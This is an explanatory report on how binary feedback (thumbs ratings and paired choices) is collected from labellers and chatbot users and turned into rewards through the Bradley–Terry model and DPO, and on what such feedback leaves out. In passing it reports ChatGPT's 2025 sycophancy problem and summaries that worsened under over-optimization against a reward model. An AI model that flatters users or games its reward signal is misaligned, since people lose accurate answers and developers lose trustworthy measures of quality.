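# Limits of binary feedback in training chat language models

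## What is binary feedback, and how does it become a reward?

Binary feedback is a judgement with two possible values. Developers of chat language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, collect it in two forms. In a paired choice, a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. In a thumbs rating, a person marks a single response as good or bad. Developers then use these judgements to change how the model behaves, a process called preference-based fine-tuning. Its best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

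A language model needs a step like this because its first stage of training only teaches it to continue text, and the text contains errors as well as facts. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A developer may want the model to recognise the misconception, but would certainly not want the model to repeat it in half of its answers. Nobody has managed to write a formula for a good answer, but people can usually tell a better answer from a worse one. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that a core reason the method works is that judging an answer is far easier than writing one.

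### From judgements to a trained model

The usual pipeline, as Rafailov and colleagues describe it, has three phases. First, the developer trains the language model on examples of good responses. Next, the language model writes pairs of responses to many prompts, people choose between them, and the developer trains a reward model on the choices. The reward model is often a copy of the language model with an added last layer that outputs a single number, and it is trained to give the chosen response a higher number than the rejected one. Finally, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely.

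The purpose of a reward model is to let that last phase run without people reading the responses. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) judged that using human feedback directly as the reward would be prohibitively expensive, and set out to cut the amount needed by several orders of magnitude. But a reward model is only a substitute for human judgement, and it is most accurate on text similar to what people judged. Developers therefore add a penalty that grows as the chat model drifts from its starting point. If the penalty is too small, the scores keep rising while quality falls. In the experiments behind OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, optimizing too hard against the reward model eventually made the summaries worse.

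### Who gives the answers

The judges may be paid labellers or ordinary users, and the two groups work under very different conditions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test, gave them detailed written instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, paid labellers by the hour rather than by the comparison, and checked their answers against the researchers' own.

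Users of a chat product give feedback in passing, without training or pay, but they wrote the prompt and know what it was for. A labeller has to guess its purpose, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the guess may differ from what the user intended. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the preference datasets for the most popular models. Many products also collect choices and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from users, but some companies may use these only to compare models, not to train them. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes datasets in which another language model replaces the human judge, or a simple rule does, such as preferring the forum answer with more upvotes.

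The format of feedback is separate from its source. A trained labeller who picks one of two responses may have spent several minutes checking facts, while a user who gives five stars out of five may be recording only a pleasant first impression, even though the star scale offers more options.

### Order and distance

Ordinal feedback ranks a model's responses or sorts them into ordered grades, without showing how far apart they are. The finishing order of a race is ordinal, since it shows that Ann beat Ben and Ben beat Cara, but not by how much. Cardinal feedback gives numbers for which a gain of 5 is worth five gains of 1. Finishing times are cardinal, so a coach can add or average them. A rating from one to five stars uses numbers, but it is still ordinal unless the step from one star to two is worth as much as the step from four to five.

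Binary feedback is about the least informative kind of ordinal feedback. A paired choice ranks two responses, and a thumbs rating sorts single responses into two grades. Neither records how much better one response is than another. Reinforcement learning requires that information because it maximises an average reward, and an average only makes sense if the differences between values are meaningful. Developers therefore have to convert ordinal feedback into cardinal rewards, usually by assuming the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model published in 1952.

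### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every item has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect these strengths with some noise. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), starts from the simplest form: the chance that a judge picks A over B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, judges pick A three times out of four. Writing each strength as e (about 2.718) raised to the power of a reward r turns this ratio into a function of the difference between two rewards:

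P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

This S-shaped curve is the logistic function. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, which estimate the chance that one player beats another from the difference in their ratings. The function predicts an even split when two responses have equal rewards. It predicts that people choose the higher-reward response 73% of the time when the rewards differ by 1, and 88% of the time when they differ by 2. Each additional point of difference multiplies the odds of choosing that response by about 2.7.

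The scale has no natural zero, since adding 10 to both rewards changes nothing. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero by shifting all the scores so that the example answers written by the labellers averaged 0.

To fit the reward model, the developer looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For one comparison, the quantity to minimise (the loss) is

loss = −log P(winner chosen over loser)

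with the probability taken from the formula above. The loss is small when the reward model already puts the winner well ahead, and large when it has the pair the wrong way round. The table gives some values. Its last column is the size of the push that one comparison exerts on the gap between the two scores, which equals 1 minus the predicted probability.

| Winner's reward minus loser's | Predicted chance of this choice | Loss | Push |
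|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The human judgement affects this calculation only by determining which response counts as the winner. Suppose a labeller compares two nearly identical pasta recipes and picks the one with the friendlier opening line. The same labeller then compares two answers about a painkiller, one with the correct maximum dose and one with ten times that dose, and picks the correct one. Both comparisons are stored as a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, with no record of how much the choice mattered. If the reward model starts with equal scores within each pair, both records have a loss of 0.69 and a push of 0.50.

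The reward model may still end up with a larger gap for the painkiller than for the pasta if labellers pick the correct dose nearly every time but split over the recipes. The Bradley–Terry assumption uses how consistently people choose a response as a measure of how much better it is, and that measure can be wrong.

A thumbs rating does not fit this loss directly, because there is no losing response whose score can be subtracted. Developers who train on thumbs ratings use other methods, such as a reward model that predicts the user's reaction.

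In several projects, labellers recorded more than which response won, but training discarded the extra information. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers rate, on a 9-point scale, how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. The researchers used these ratings to check quality, but the loss includes only the winner. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine responses at a time, then split each ranking into all its pairs, which makes 36 pairs for nine responses. The pair of first and ninth place gets the same label as the pair of first and second. Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* that almost everyone still trains on rankings reduced to "chosen" and "rejected" and keeps any ratings separate. Christiano and colleagues kept a little more information by letting judges declare a tie, which entered the loss as half a win for each side.

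### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, uses the same labels but needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. For any reward r and any strength β of the penalty for drifting, an exact formula gives the best possible chat model in the last phase of the pipeline. The formula multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for r gives β × log(new probability ÷ starting probability), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is hard to compute, but it cancels because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The developer can therefore use the log-ratio part as the reward in the Bradley–Terry loss and train the chat model on it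 directly, so the chat model in effect serves as its own reward model. Each step raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger when the model currently has the pair in the wrong order. The label still records only which response won, so DPO also treats the pasta and painkiller examples alike.

The same formula shows why it matters whether the reward gaps are the right size. If β = 0.5, then in the best possible chat model, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds of the better response over the worse one by about 7, and a gap of 2 multiplies them by about 55. The finished model's behaviour therefore depends heavily on the size of these gaps, which labellers never stated.

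### From early experiments to current practice

Researchers used paired choices to train programs before chat models existed. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues asked contractors to choose between two video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a program playing Atari games or controlling a simulated robot. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer, and about an hour of these answers was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

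In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts and released a dataset of about 65,000 comparisons. People preferred summaries from their model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had learned only from example summaries, the figure was 43%. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to general instructions with InstructGPT. Their labellers preferred outputs from its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The trained labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose comparisons they had not been trained on about 70% of the time.

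The models in these results are long obsolete, but paired choices are still in use. NVIDIA, which publishes more of its training recipes than most developers, used them in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). Its human-feedback data combines paid annotations, votes from Arena (a public website where visitors compare the answers of two models), and a synthetic set on safety. The reward model has changed more than the data. It is a full language model that writes out the strengths and weaknesses of both responses, then scores each for helpfulness and ranks the two.

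The biggest change is that a smaller share of training now relies on preferences. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes three sources of reward: human feedback; verifiable rewards, where a program checks, say, a mathematical answer against a known solution; and rubrics, where a language model grades a response against a list of explicit criteria. Training on verifiable or rubric-graded tasks is now a standard stage, according to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026).

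In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA uses verifiable rewards for the primary stage of reinforcement learning, then adds a separate RLHF stage to improve instruction-following, robustness and the general quality of interaction. The larger of the two models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) also gets both kinds of training. The smaller one, Lightning, gets supervised examples and verifiable rewards but no RLHF.

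OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar mixture for ChatGPT. The company trains with reward signals "from a variety of sources", which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe as well as whether users like them. OpenAI says the relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour, but the account does not give the weights, so an outsider cannot tell from it how much of ChatGPT's manner comes from binary feedback. Binary feedback probably has the most effect where no program can check the answer, such as in the tone of a reply or the choice between two poems.

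## Why do chat products ask for a thumb or a choice between two answers?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each put two buttons under their chatbot's answers, one for good and one for bad. Users can usually add more detail, but few do. The companies' help pages on feedback give no reason for choosing two options over something like five stars, so this section relies on explanations from other companies, research on interfaces and, in places, inference.

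### The controls in use

Google gives the fullest description in *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, as it stood in April 2026. A signed-in Gemini user clicks "Good response" or "Bad response" and can then pick a reason, such as "Offensive / Unsafe", write a comment and attach files or images from earlier in the conversation. Google tells users that picking a reason helps it understand the rating. People with school accounts, and those who have Gemini Advanced through work, can't add comments or attachments.

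Claude has thumbs up and thumbs down buttons, and choosing either opens a feedback form. The owner of a business account can turn these ratings off for the whole organisation, according to Anthropic's *Manage user feedback settings on Team and Enterprise plans*.

ChatGPT has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons too. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reports that in May 2024 a thumbs-down brought up a list of preset reasons, whereas a year earlier it had opened a text box. ChatGPT also sometimes showed two responses and asked which was better. OpenAI was still collecting both kinds of judgement in 2025, according to its account of that year's sycophancy problem.

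On Arena, formerly called LMArena, the main activity is choosing between two answers. According to LMArena's *Learn how your votes power transparent AI progress*, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, and only then learns which models wrote them. Visitors can also call a tie or say that neither answer is good enough. They can't vote in Direct Mode, where they chat with one chosen model.

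NVIDIA has a comparison tool for annotators that works much like Arena but has more options. Annotators can strongly prefer A, prefer A, call a tie, prefer B or strongly prefer B, and they can also mark both outputs as bad or skip the pair. Companies can reasonably ask for this much detail from people who have set aside time for the job, but they give the public fewer options.

Most other products follow the same pattern as the big chatbots. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 products and features, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, a joint study by academic researchers and the online marketplace eBay. Of the 40, 32 had some way to give feedback. The typical format was a binary vote, most often thumbs, and many products followed it with preset reasons, a text box or both. Nearly all of the 32 invited negative feedback.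 Far fewer invited positive feedback, and some that did asked for less detail about it.

A click also lets the company use the conversation around it. Google keeps rated Gemini conversations for up to three years and has trained staff review them. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company can store the whole conversation for up to five years, detached from the user's ID, and train on it. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that OpenAI may train on the entire conversation if a user rates a response, even if that user has opted out of training. A company that receives a thumbs-down can therefore often work out what went wrong by reading the exchange, but the user has told it only that the response was bad, unless they also filled in the rest of the form.

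### Less effort and more replies

The usual explanation for asking for binary feedback is that people will actually give it. The best-known evidence comes from Netflix, which tested thumbs against its five-star scale in 2016. Thumbs drew three times as many ratings, and Netflix dropped the stars the following year.

A film service is an imperfect guide to chat, though. Someone who rates a film has usually spent an hour or two on it, and Netflix uses the rating to recommend that person's next film. A chatbot user may read dozens of answers in a day, often in the middle of other work, and a thumb mostly helps the company improve a later model. Film ratings also record taste, which a viewer can hardly get wrong, whereas a chatbot user can easily give a thumbs-up to a false answer. Netflix's figure shows that thumbs bring in more ratings, but it doesn't measure whether each one is as useful as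 a star rating.

The eBay study offers some direct evidence on effort in giving feedback on generative AI. Frik and colleagues interviewed 13 eBay users over Zoom, gave each an imagined problem with one of eBay's AI features, and watched them try to report it in a clickable mock-up. The researchers also showed them alternatives to the thumbs, which the testers mostly liked less. A plain text link was easy to miss and gave them no way to vote quickly. When a flag appeared next to the thumbs, some were unsure how it differed from a thumbs-down. Five stars seemed to require too fine a judgement, with "too many shades of gray", as one tester put it. Some of the 24 eBay employees who reviewed existing products for the study also thought five levels were too precise for the question.

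Frik and colleagues recommend thumbs for this reason, and eBay plans to adopt some of their recommendations, so at least one company has backed the effort argument after its own study. But the study measured how comfortable people were with the controls, not how many would use them. Most users ignore the buttons, which the testers couldn't do because each received $50 to spend an hour giving feedback.

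Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey gives a rough idea of which feedback controls people choose when several are available. In May 2023 they questioned 526 ChatGPT users, recruited through social media, AI forums and Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Of these, 76% had used the thumbs, 63% had answered when ChatGPT asked whether a regenerated response was better, worse or the same, and only 29% had written a comment. Among those who used the thumbs, 53% said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT, compared with 26% of those who wrote comments. The survey shows that people clicked more than they typed, but it doesn't show whether they prefer two options to five, because ChatGPT had no star scale.

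### How few people reply even so

The figure from server logs is much lower than the one from the survey. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied a coding assistant inside Google's internal code editor. They randomly sampled 372 developers from everyone who had sent it more than ten requests between 10 March and 11 May 2025. In that period, these developers had about 6,300 conversations with the assistant, totalling about 36,000 turns. They gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 turns (0.6%), in about 120 conversations (2%).

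On average, each developer had 97 turns and gave about half a rating. Only about 120 conversations contained a rating, so at most about 120 developers rated anything, and at least two thirds of the sample pressed neither button in nine weeks.

The survey and the logs differ so much partly because Cooper and Zafiroglu were looking for people who had given feedback, and partly because people tend to misjudge their own habits. The two studies also count different things. Someone who rates just one of thirty answers in each session could truthfully report giving feedback every time they use the product.

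Nam and colleagues attribute the low rate to a lack of motivation to interrupt work. That seems plausible, but they did not test it, as they mainly wanted to find signs of satisfaction in the developers' own messages. The rate may also differ elsewhere. Google's developers were using a colleague's product during working hours, which could make them more willing than the public to give feedback, or less likely to because they were busier.

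A low reply rate matters less if the people who reply resemble those who don't. Cooper and Zafiroglu found that daily users of ChatGPT were more likely than others to use the thumbs, although the association was weak. Among the 78 respondents who had not given feedback through any of the three controls, the most common reason was not knowing they could (35%). A company that trains on thumbs therefore learns most from regular users who noticed the buttons and felt strongly enough to press one. Stars would have the same problem, and probably a worse one if they discouraged more people from replying.

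### Calibration, product tests and training

Another argument for two options is that a company doesn't have to adjust for differences in how people use a rating scale. Suppose Ana gives five stars to any answer that works, while Ben gives the same answer three and saves five for answers that impress him. If more people like Ben use the product one week, the average rating falls even though the answers are no worse. The company could correct for this by comparing each rating with that person's average, but it would need many ratings from each person. At the rate in the Google logs, it would have about one rating for every two people after nine weeks.

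Thumbs only partly solve this problem, because Ana and Ben may still disagree about how good an answer must be to deserve a thumbs-up. Paired choices deal with it much better because only the order of the two responses counts. Ben may be harsher than Ana, but he is equally harsh on both responses. The feedback pages of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't mention calibration, so this explanation of the companies' motives is an inference.

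Companies also want a simple number, such as the share of thumbs that point up, for A/B tests, in which they give two versions of a product to two random groups of users and compare the results. In its account of the sycophancy problem, OpenAI lists thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences among the figures it checks when it tries out a new model on a small group of users. This doesn't explain why OpenAI settled on two options, since an average star rating would be just as easy to chart, although a rise of 0.1 would be harder to interpret because star ratings are ordinal.

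The number of ratings probably matters more to such tests than their format. A company needs roughly 10,000 ratings to measure the share of thumbs-up to within about one percentage point. If users rate 0.6% of responses, that takes about 1.7 million responses for each version. ChatGPT produces that many very quickly, but a small product might wait months, and a feedback button that tripled the share of responses rated would cut the wait to a third.

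Arena has a more explicit reason for asking for a choice. LMArena describes the site as a tournament, so it needs votes between two models. According to LMArena, anonymous pairings, varied prompts and changing voters reduce bias and make it possible to rank models.

Paired choices also suit existing training methods, because they can go straight into the Bradley–Terry loss or DPO. Cooper and Zafiroglu infer that this shaped ChatGPT's controls, and that OpenAI moved from the feedback it first wanted to feedback it could easily process. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, it ran a competition for written reports of risks and harms, with prizes of $500 in credits. In May 2023, clicking a thumb still opened a text box, with checkboxes for whether the answer was helpful, true and harmless. A year later, users who clicked thumbs-down first saw a list of preset reasons instead of the text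 box.

According to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which Cooper and Zafiroglu cite, the company used ChatGPT users' reports of false answers, along with other comparisons, to train reward models that made GPT-4 less prone to invent facts. But OpenAI has not said that it chose the buttons to make training easier, and the change has other possible explanations. For example, users can pick a preset reason faster than they can write a comment. The training argument also applies better to paired choices than to thumbs, which need a different method, such as training a model to predict them, as Meta did with heart reactions.

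### Why people rarely explain a bad answer

Nearly all of these products let users say more than good or bad, but few users do. Research suggests that the effort of explaining is a bigger obstacle than the lack of a text box.

In *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Johns Hopkins University and Adobe interviewed 16 people about what they do when a chatbot gets something wrong. Eleven regularly used chatbots for complex jobs such as coding and research, and five used them for simpler things. The feedback studied was mostly what users typed to the chatbot, such as a request to fix a paragraph. The most common response was to repeat or rephrase the request, which one participant attributed to "sheer laziness". Others started a new chat, tried a rival product or finished the job themselves. Several of the less experienced users had not known that they could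 give feedback.

Sharma and colleagues group the obstacles into four barriers, derived from the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of cooperative conversation: be relevant, truthful, clear and as informative as the situation requires. In each case, the chatbot's failure makes the user less cooperative too.

- **Common ground.** The chatbot loses track of the task, and the user gives up on correcting it. Ten of the 16 participants complained of lost context.
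- **Verifiability.** The chatbot invents facts or sources. Checking everything takes too long, so the user goes by what one participant called "a gut check".
- **Communication.** The chatbot doesn't ask what the user means, and the user can't put the problem into words. As one participant said of wrong answers, "explaining why is hard".
- **Informativeness.** The chatbot does too much or too little, and the user replies with something like "try again", which gives it nothing to work with.

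The verifiability and communication barriers affect thumbs as well as comments. People who haven't checked an answer can't rate its accuracy on any scale, and a text box won't help people who can't say what is wrong with a paragraph.

The researchers then built FeedbackGPT, a version of the ChatGPT interface with extra tools for giving feedback. Users could highlight a passage and comment on it, undo a turn, compare two versions side by side, or ask for an explanation of how the model had interpreted their request. They could also open a panel with questions from the model to help them turn a vague complaint into a specific instruction. FeedbackGPT used GPT-4o without any extra training. Twenty people spent at least 20 minutes on a writing task with ChatGPT and another 20 on a different task with FeedbackGPT, in random order.

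| | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback messages tied to the goal of the task | 32% | 58% |
| Feedback messages specific enough to act on | 66% | 91% |
| Clearly worded feedback messages | 78% | 85% |
| Average length of a feedback message, in characters | 242 | 585 |
| Users' rating of their own productivity, out of 5 | 3.63 | 3.65 |
| Users' rating of the finished text, out of 5 | 3.87 | 3.91 |

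The increases in relevance, specificity and length were large. The difference in clarity was small enough to be due to chance, and people still wrote things like "Need one more version". The extra work brought no benefit that the users noticed, since they rated their productivity and the finished text about the same with both systems. Nine of the 20 felt that the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them.

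The experiment shows that an interface can get much better feedback from people willing to put in the effort. These participants had volunteered for an hour-long study and, more importantly, each comment they made could improve the draft in front of them. A person who fills in a form for OpenAI or Google doesn't get a better answer in return. Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers could use the highlights and comments to train models, but did not try it.

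The eBay prototype asks for much less. After pressing a thumb, a user sees a form with a text box and, for a thumbs-down, eight preset reasons, but can send the thumb without filling in any of it. Frik and colleagues argue against required fields because people who think they must give details may close the form without sending even the thumb.

Most testers liked the combination. They found the presets quick, and several thought the company was more likely to act on feedback that came with both a category for sorting and a comment for detail. But the tests also exposed several ways in which a simple form can mislead:

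- Testers disagreed about whether a thumb rated the answer on the screen or the whole feature, even when the feature had produced only one thing.
- Most either assumed they could pick only one reason or were unsure.
- They took "unsafe" to mean physical danger, when the researchers also had harassment and bullying in mind.
- When the imagined problem was harmful content or a technical fault, some passed over the thumbs and looked for a way to report it, because a thumb looked like a vote and not a complaint.

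That last finding suggests that thumbs undercount the most serious problems, since people who encounter them may look for another way to report them and give up. Frik and colleagues recommend a separate "Report a problem" link and plainer labels, such as "Offensive or biased", in the list of reasons. Both are easy to add alongside the thumbs.

eBay funded the study, employed two of its four authors and edited the manuscript to protect confidential information, although the two outside authors ran and analysed the user tests. The testers were all eBay users aged 36 to 70, so the findings about wording may not carry over to a general chatbot. More importantly, nobody has yet used the form on a real problem, so the tests can't show how many customers would fill it in or whether their answers would improve a model.

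### Do the buttons limit public participation?

More broadly, Cooper and Zafiroglu object that these controls give the public very little say in how companies develop language models. Only people who already use the product can comment, and they can do so only individually and on single answers. They can't discuss an answer with other users through the interface, or change a rating after thinking it over. Only 11% of the 152 respondents who had written comments to OpenAI had received any follow-up. Cooper and Zafiroglu conclude that the controls reinforce the imbalance of power between companies and the public, and they want companies to discuss with affected groups what the technology is for, as well as how it should phrase its answers.

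Cooper and Zafiroglu support this partly with the motives the 152 respondents gave. Most wanted to help AI development, comment on a particular use, report a fault or suggest a feature. Social or ethical concerns were the least common of the listed motives. They attribute this focus on performance to the interface's design. But these respondents had used the text box, where they could write whatever they liked. If they still wrote mostly about performance, the two buttons can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps a box beside one answer encourages people to comment on that answer, or perhaps people who open a chatbot to get something done mainly care whether it works. We can't separate these explanations using the survey, because everyone in it had used the same interface.

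One argument for easy controls is that they let more people take part. Of the survey respondents who had given feedback through ChatGPT's controls, 95% found it easy. A thumb takes a second and requires no writing skill, so people can use it in a language they read but don't write well. Comments take more time and skill, and the survey suggests that relying on them could favor experienced users, since people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely than others to have written one. The association was weak, about as weak as the one between daily use and thumbs, but it gives no reason to think that replacing buttons with text would bring in a wider public.

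Some of the complaints have simple remedies. Companies could tell users what happened to their feedback. They could also let people withdraw or change a rating, which eBay's testers thought would be useful for feedback sent "in the heat of the moment". But no rating control can give people the say they want in what the technology is for. Someone who thinks a school should not use chatbots at all cannot express this by rating a chatbot's answer, whether with a thumb, five stars or a page of comments.

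Companies have tried other methods for such questions. Cooper and Zafiroglu describe experiments in which Anthropic drew up principles for Claude through public deliberation and Meta held community forums on rules for generative AI. They consider even these experiments too narrow because the participants mostly discussed how a finished model should answer. Frik and colleagues want to keep the thumbs but accept much of the criticism. They classify feedback forms as "work" or "consultation", which rank near the bottom of the scales researchers use to grade public participation, and argue that companies should also involve users in design decisions.

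## What does a single binary answer leave out?

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to write an email to a landlord who is keeping a £900 deposit because of scuffs on a wall. The chatbot offers two drafts. Draft A is short and polite, but it cites a 14-day legal deadline for payment that doesn't exist where the tenant lives. Draft B gets the law right, but it is six paragraphs long and threatens court action in the first. The tenant clicks on A and sends it.

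The company now knows that this tenant chose A over B. The table lists what it doesn't know.

| Missing information | In the tenant's case | What could record it |
|---|---|---|
| Preference strength | A may have seemed far better or barely better | A finer scale |
| A tie | Either draft might have done | A "same" option or a midpoint on a scale |
| Both bad | The tenant may have disliked both drafts | A "both bad" option or a separate score for each draft |
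| Confidence | The tenant may have checked the law or guessed | A question about confidence |
| The part at fault | One sentence of A is false | A highlight or a comment |
| The quality that decided it | A may have won on length or on tone | Separate scores for each quality, or a comment |
| Later usefulness | The landlord may pay or refuse | A question some weeks later |

A scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a midpoint for ties, could record how strongly people prefer a response, if they use it reliably. It would not show that A won on tone or that the landlord refused to pay. It would also leave confidence unclear, because a tenant who picks "slightly better" may see a small difference or may be unsure about a large one. Developers can also try to infer strength from how consistently many people choose the same response, but *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that they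 often have only one choice for each comparison.

A thumbs rating leaves out slightly different information. If the tenant had seen only draft A and given it a thumbs-up, the company would know that A was acceptable, which the paired choice doesn't show. It would not know whether the tenant would have preferred another draft.

### What paid annotators can add

Annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an NVIDIA dataset, recorded how much better one response was and justified their choice in 10 to 50 words. They could also mark both responses as invalid, but only for egregious failures. The annotators in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) chose between A, B, a tie, and "both bad / cannot judge". Even with these options, an annotator who knows that both answers are wrong gives the same label as one who can't tell.

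People use options other than picking a winner when they have them. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) analysed 57,477 votes from Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, and 31% were ties. If the site had forced a choice, it would have recorded a winner for each of those votes.

Several yes-or-no questions can record the reason for a choice without a finer scale. To evaluate InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers score each response's overall quality from 1 to 7 and answer eleven yes-or-no questions, such as whether it made up facts, broke a constraint in the instructions or gave harmful advice. Together, the yes-or-no answers show much more about what went wrong than a single score does.

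### Counting the information in an answer

Information theory measures information in bits. One bit is what someone learns from the result of a fair coin toss. The entropy of an answer is the average number of bits it supplies, and it depends on how hard the answer is to predict:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possible answer and Σ means adding up over all of them. With two options, entropy peaks at one bit, when both are equally likely. If 90% of thumbs point up, the average thumb carries only 0.47 bits, because most of the time it is the answer the company expected.

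A five-point scale can carry up to log₂ 5, or 2.32, bits, but only if people use all five points equally often. If half of ratings are five stars, a quarter are four stars and an eighth are three stars, with the rest split evenly between two stars and one, the scale carries 1.88 bits. A list of eight preset reasons, like the one eBay tested, could add as many as three bits to a thumbs-down, which is more than a company could gain by replacing thumbs with five stars.

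These figures are upper limits because entropy measures only how varied the answers are. A user who clicks at random produces answers that vary as much as possible but carry no information about quality. Xing proves more generally that a choice can have the maximum entropy of one bit without giving the developer any information about which response is better.

Real ratings carry much less information than the theoretical limits allow. In *How Many Bits Per Rating*, Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues (2012) estimated the information in film ratings from people who had rated the same film twice. The better someone's first rating predicts the second, the more information both must contain about a stable opinion. By this measure, a two-point scale carried 0.42 bits per rating, a six-point scale 0.83 and a ten-point scale 0.81. The finer scales carried about twice as much as the two-point scale, but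 far less than their theoretical limits of 2.58 and 3.32 bits.

A company might still collect more information in total with thumbs up or down. A threefold rise in the number of ratings, like the one at Netflix, would more than make up for halving the information in each. The comparison is rough because the two sets of figures come from different sites and different scales.

### What a labeller's choice is worth

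To turn the 73% agreement rate among InstructGPT's labellers into bits, suppose that one response in every pair is truly better and that each labeller picks it with the same probability, q. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.73

which gives q ≈ 0.84. Before seeing a choice, a developer with no idea which response is better faces one bit of uncertainty. After seeing it, the developer can be 84% sure, and the entropy of an 84–16 split is 0.64 bits. The choice has therefore supplied about 0.36 bits, roughly a third of the maximum.

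Ouyang and colleagues also hired a separate group of labellers who had not taken the screening test and whose choices did not go into training. These labellers agreed with one another more often, 77.3% of the time. By the same calculation, they would be right 87% of the time and each choice would be worth 0.44 bits, though higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean better judgement.

The calculation assumes that labellers make their mistakes independently. If they do, a majority of three will be right about 93% of the time. But many people reading the tenant's two drafts would miss the same false deadline, and so would agree on the wrong answer. Shared mistakes raise agreement without raising accuracy, so the true accuracy could be well below 84%. The calculation also assumes that labellers are as likely to reject A when A is better as to reject B when B is better. Labellers who tend to pick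 whichever response comes first would break that assumption.

Pairs also differ in difficulty. If labellers were always right on 46% of pairs and guessed at random on the other 54%, they would still agree 73% of the time, and they would be right only 73% of the time overall. A choice would then carry about 0.16 bits of information for a developer who couldn't tell the easy pairs from the hard ones.

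Xing distinguishes pairs that are hard to compare because the responses are about equally good from those where an important difference is hard to notice. Both can produce an even split of votes, which the Bradley–Terry model represents as a small difference in reward. In Xing's model, when people's attention is low, halving it roughly quadruples the number of choices a developer needs to identify the better response.

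### Mistakes and differences of taste

The biggest problem with the 0.36-bit figure is that it assumes all disagreement is error. Suppose 84% of tenants want a short email, 16% want a thorough one, and everyone picks exactly what they want. Two tenants chosen at random will still agree only 73% of the time, even though nobody has made a mistake. The 0.64 bits that the calculation counted as noise would then be information about what each tenant wants.

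Agreement rates alone can't distinguish between the two explanations. Ouyang and colleagues suggest collecting several labels for each comparison to find out where people disagree, but most of their own comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each because of cost. Several labels would show a developer that people disagreed, but not why.

Asking the same person twice helps separate differences in taste from inconsistency. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied how people want chatbots to use remembered information about them. Ten participants came back after three days and judged the same pairs of responses again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Differences in taste between people can't explain the changes, so much of what looks like taste elsewhere may be inconsistency. But ten people is a very small sample, and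 it may be unusually hard to judge how much personal detail an answer should include.

The participants used a five-point scale, and their "slightly better" choices were less consistent than their "much better" ones, so the researchers used only the "much better" choices when they tested models. They couldn't have done this with a binary record, because both kinds of choice would have looked the same.

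### Whether the answer proved useful

The tenant clicks before anyone knows whether the landlord will pay, so the company couldn't find that out by using a finer scale or a more careful rater. Ouyang and colleagues had a similar problem with paid labellers. They originally asked whether each response was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. The problem comes from relying on people's judgement in the moment, so five-star ratings would have it as well as thumbs up or down.

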